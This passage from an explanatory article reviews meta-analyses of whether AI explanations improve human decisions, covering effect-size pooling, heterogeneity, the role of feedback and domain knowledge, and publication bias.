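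Paying people more would help show whether they lack motivation or knowledge. If the participants in Wang and Yin's forest experiment could have checked the explanations but didn't bother, a large bonus for right answers would probably have made the explanations more useful. If they didn't know enough about trees, the bonus would have made little difference. It should help more on recidivism than on forests, because people have something to check the explanations against. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied pay only on mazes, where everyone already had the necessary knowledge.

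## What meta-analyses find

Many of the experiments so far were too small to detect a benefit of two or three percentage points. A meta-analysis can partly solve this by combining many experiments into one estimate. The newest one, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, found that people gained more from working with an AI when it provided explanations. An earlier meta-analysis found that explanations added almost nothing to an AI's predictions. Both can be right because they come from different comparisons.

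### How researchers pool results

Experiments measure performance in different units, so researchers convert each result to a common scale by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how much people within a group typically differ. On Alufaisan and colleagues' income task, people who saw rules with the predictions were right 73% of the time, and people who saw only the predictions were right 70%. The standard deviation was 10.6 points, so the standardised effect is 3/10.6, or 0.28. On the recidivism task, people who saw rules were 3.9 points less accurate and the standard deviation was 7.0, so the effect is about −0.55. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Hedges' $g$ is the same measure with a correction for small samples.

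The pooled effect is a weighted average:

$$\hat g = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, g_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{v_i + \tau^2}.$$

Here $v_i$ is the uncertainty in result $g_i$ from having a limited number of participants, so larger experiments count for more. The term $\tau^2$ measures heterogeneity, which is how much the true effects vary between experiments. Another measure of heterogeneity, $I^2$, is the share of the variation in results that isn't due to chance.

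When the true effect varies widely between experiments, the average may be a poor guide to any particular case. A 95% confidence interval shows the uncertainty about the average. A prediction interval, which is often much wider, shows where the true effect in a new, similar experiment would probably fall.

### Gains over working alone

The 2026 analysis covers only generative AI, such as language models, and combines 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61). But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). Explanations were associated with a larger gain over working alone (p = 0.002).

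The explanations may not have caused the larger gain, because the analysis compares experiments that used explanations with others that didn't, and the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, people gained more when the AI was better at the task than they were, mostly in decision tasks. If researchers add explanations to advice about decisions more often than to drafts of text, gains will be larger in the experiments with explanations even if nobody reads them. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each characteristic separately, without correcting for the number of tests, and call these results exploratory.

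Most of the explanations were also probably text that a language model wrote, which is different from a chart of feature contributions. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's earlier meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It is closer to the experiments in the previous sections because most of its AI systems were not generative. The table compares people using AI with people alone, and with whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI.

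| Effect sizes included | Compared with the person alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| All (370) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| With explanations (142) | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| Without explanations (228) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |
| AI better alone (249) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
| Person better alone (121) | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) |

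Explanations made no detectable difference, but the evidence is not strong enough to support Vaccaro and colleagues' suggestion that researchers give them less attention. Experiments could be included even if they had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so this too is largely a comparison between different experiments. If researchers tended to add explanations to harder tasks, the average could miss a real benefit. Heterogeneity was also very high, with an $I^2$ of 94% for the first column and 98% for the second.

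The last two rows show that people gained from AI whether or not they were better than it at the task. The sign in the second column changes partly because people using AI have to beat the AI alone when it is better at the task, but only their own unaided performance when they are better. Vaccaro and colleagues also think that people who are better than the AI are better at judging when to trust it. They cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%, which is worse than the AI alone.

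### Predictions with and without explanations

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies that compared how well people decide when they see an AI's prediction with an explanation and when they see the prediction alone. The search found 393 papers, and 33 were relevant. Only nine of these reported enough information and met the other criteria, which were a classification task, accuracy as the measure and separate groups of participants.

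People who saw predictions with explanations did better than people working alone by 0.59 standard deviations (0.39 to 0.79), based on 33 comparisons and 5,083 participants. They did better than people who saw predictions without explanations by just 0.07 standard deviations (−0.15 to 0.30), based on 11 comparisons and 999 participants. The first figure includes the benefit of the predictions themselves, so it is weak evidence about the effect of explanations.

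If the standard deviation of accuracy between people is about 9 percentage points, an effect of 0.07 is a gain of 0.6 points, with an interval from −1.4 to +2.7. The average benefit could be 2 points, which would matter to a bank that handles thousands of loans. The prediction interval runs from −0.59 to 0.74, so a new experiment could plausibly find anything from a drop in accuracy of about 5 points to a gain of nearly 7.

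Schemmer and colleagues count a confidence score as a kind of explanation. Without the two comparisons that tested only confidence scores, the same pooling method gives an effect of about 0.11 (−0.20 to 0.41).

They considered splitting the results by explanation method but had too few studies. The following table shows how few.

| What people saw with the prediction | Comparisons | People | Effects |
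|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 3 | 223 | −0.55, 0.28, 0.59 |
| Highlighted words or passages | 3 | 321 | −0.09, −0.02, 0.01 |
| Feature contributions | 1 | 18 | −0.49 |
| Similar cases | 1 | 23 | 1.36 |
| Similar meals or ingredient lists | 1 | 84 | 0.50 |
| Confidence score | 2 | 330 | −0.03, 0.02 |
| Counterfactuals | 0 | 0 | – |

The result for feature contributions comes from the very small SHAP experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy. The large effect for similar cases comes from an experiment on insulin doses with groups of 15 and 8 people. These figures can't show whether Wang and Yin were right to favour feature contributions, and the nine papers don't include their experiments.

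Schemmer and colleagues split the results by type of data. Compared with people working alone, people given predictions with explanations did much better on text (0.72) but no better on tables of facts (0.01). The text results again include the benefit of the predictions, so they don't show that explanations work better on text. The three comparisons with highlighted text isolate the effect of explanations, and all three effects are close to zero. However, those comparisons come from a single experiment on toxic comments, and the result for tables comes from only two papers.

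Newer experiments could change the pooled estimate. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), for example, non-experts who inspected electronic products for defects were more precise with an explainable AI than with one that gave no explanations.

### Explanations with feedback

People may need practice to learn when an explanation suggests that the model is wrong. A clerk could discover that the model often errs when the bar for missed payments is much longer than the others, but only if she finds out whether each borrower repaid.

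Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for this effect in the studies from the 2024 meta-analysis, using a method that adjusts for selective publication. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.48). With both explanations and feedback, they did better by an estimated 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48). The estimated difference between the two conditions was 0.60 (0 to 0.94). In experiments without explanations, feedback had no clear effect.

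The positive estimate comes from 24 effect sizes in only four papers, and none of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback. In one of those papers, Alufaisan and colleagues told everyone whether each answer was right, but showing rules with the predictions had no measurable benefit over showing the predictions alone. In another, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations did no better than confidence scores. The good results with feedback and explanations may therefore be due more to the tasks or the predictions than to the explanations. Berger and colleagues say that establishing a cause requires experiments that vary feedback directly.

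### Whether results differ by domain knowledge

None of these meta-analyses estimates the effect of explanations separately for people with more and less domain knowledge. The 2024 meta-analysis comes closest by comparing experts with non-experts, but it covers every kind of AI assistance. Both groups did worse with AI assistance than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23. They improved on working alone by nearly the same amount, 0.63 and 0.67.

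The paper may have swapped its labels for experts and non-experts. It attributes 235 of its 370 effect sizes to experts, but 164 come from crowd workers, which would leave at most 206 for experts. If experts are the smaller group, with 135 effect sizes, and explanations were equally common in both groups, only about 52 effect sizes would concern experts who saw explanations. Most of those would still compare people using explained predictions with people or AI working alone.

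Schemmer and colleagues suggest that future work take people's knowledge of the task into account. Their sample contains only online studies, with participants from platforms such as Mechanical Turk, so it can't show how explanations affect professionals.

Reliably comparing familiar and unfamiliar tasks would take many more experiments. Suppose the true benefit of explanations is 0.3 standard deviations larger on familiar tasks, and true effects vary as much as in the 11 comparisons above. With 50 people per group, researchers would then need about 20 comparisons on each kind of task for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

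### What an average can hide

The pooled effects of explanations combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. If people always responded to written explanations as lay people did in Xu and colleagues' experiment on skin photographs, explanations would raise overall accuracy by 3.7 points with an AI that is right 90% of the time, but lower it by about 0.9 points with one that is right half the time. Experiments could therefore disagree even if people responded the same way in all of them, just because researchers chose different shares of wrong advice.

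To avoid this problem, researchers would have to pool the results for right and wrong advice separately, but many experiments don't report them that way. Raees and Papangelis excluded several studies from their review for measuring only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust, so explainability accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. Even a strong correlation would not show that people trusted the AI in the right cases. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 user studies and classified their designs and measures, but did not pool effects.

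The standardised scale can also make equal benefits look different. Vaccaro and colleagues note that some experiments used as few as 15 images and others as many as 500. Suppose that people are right about 70% of the time on average, that their true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points, and that an explanation raises accuracy by 3 points. The standardised effect would be about 0.56 with 500 images per person but only about 0.23 with 15, because luck adds more variation to people's scores when they judge fewer images.

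None of the nine papers that Schemmer and colleagues analysed used random explanations as a control, so even the estimate of 0.07 may include a placebo effect.

The heavy use of crowd workers may also distort the averages. In the 2026 analysis, crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants (p < 0.001), though the 2024 meta-analysis found almost no difference (0.62 against 0.66). Both results are for AI assistance as a whole, so they don't show whether crowd workers gain less from explanations.

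Selective publication is another possible source of error. If small experiments with disappointing results tend to stay unpublished, the small experiments that are published will report larger effects on average than the large ones. Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern in both of their analyses when they compared people using AI with people working alone. They found no clear evidence of it in either analysis when they compared people using AI with the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The pattern doesn't prove that results are missing, because small experiments can also differ from large ones in other ways, such as supervising participants more closely.

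The effect of selective publication on the comparison between explained and unexplained predictions is harder to guess. Journals may prefer studies in which explanations work, but a finding that a popular method fails can also attract attention. Incomplete reporting is a more definite problem. Schemmer and colleagues had only 11 of these comparisons, largely because many papers didn't report how much accuracy varied among people who saw only the AI's predictions.
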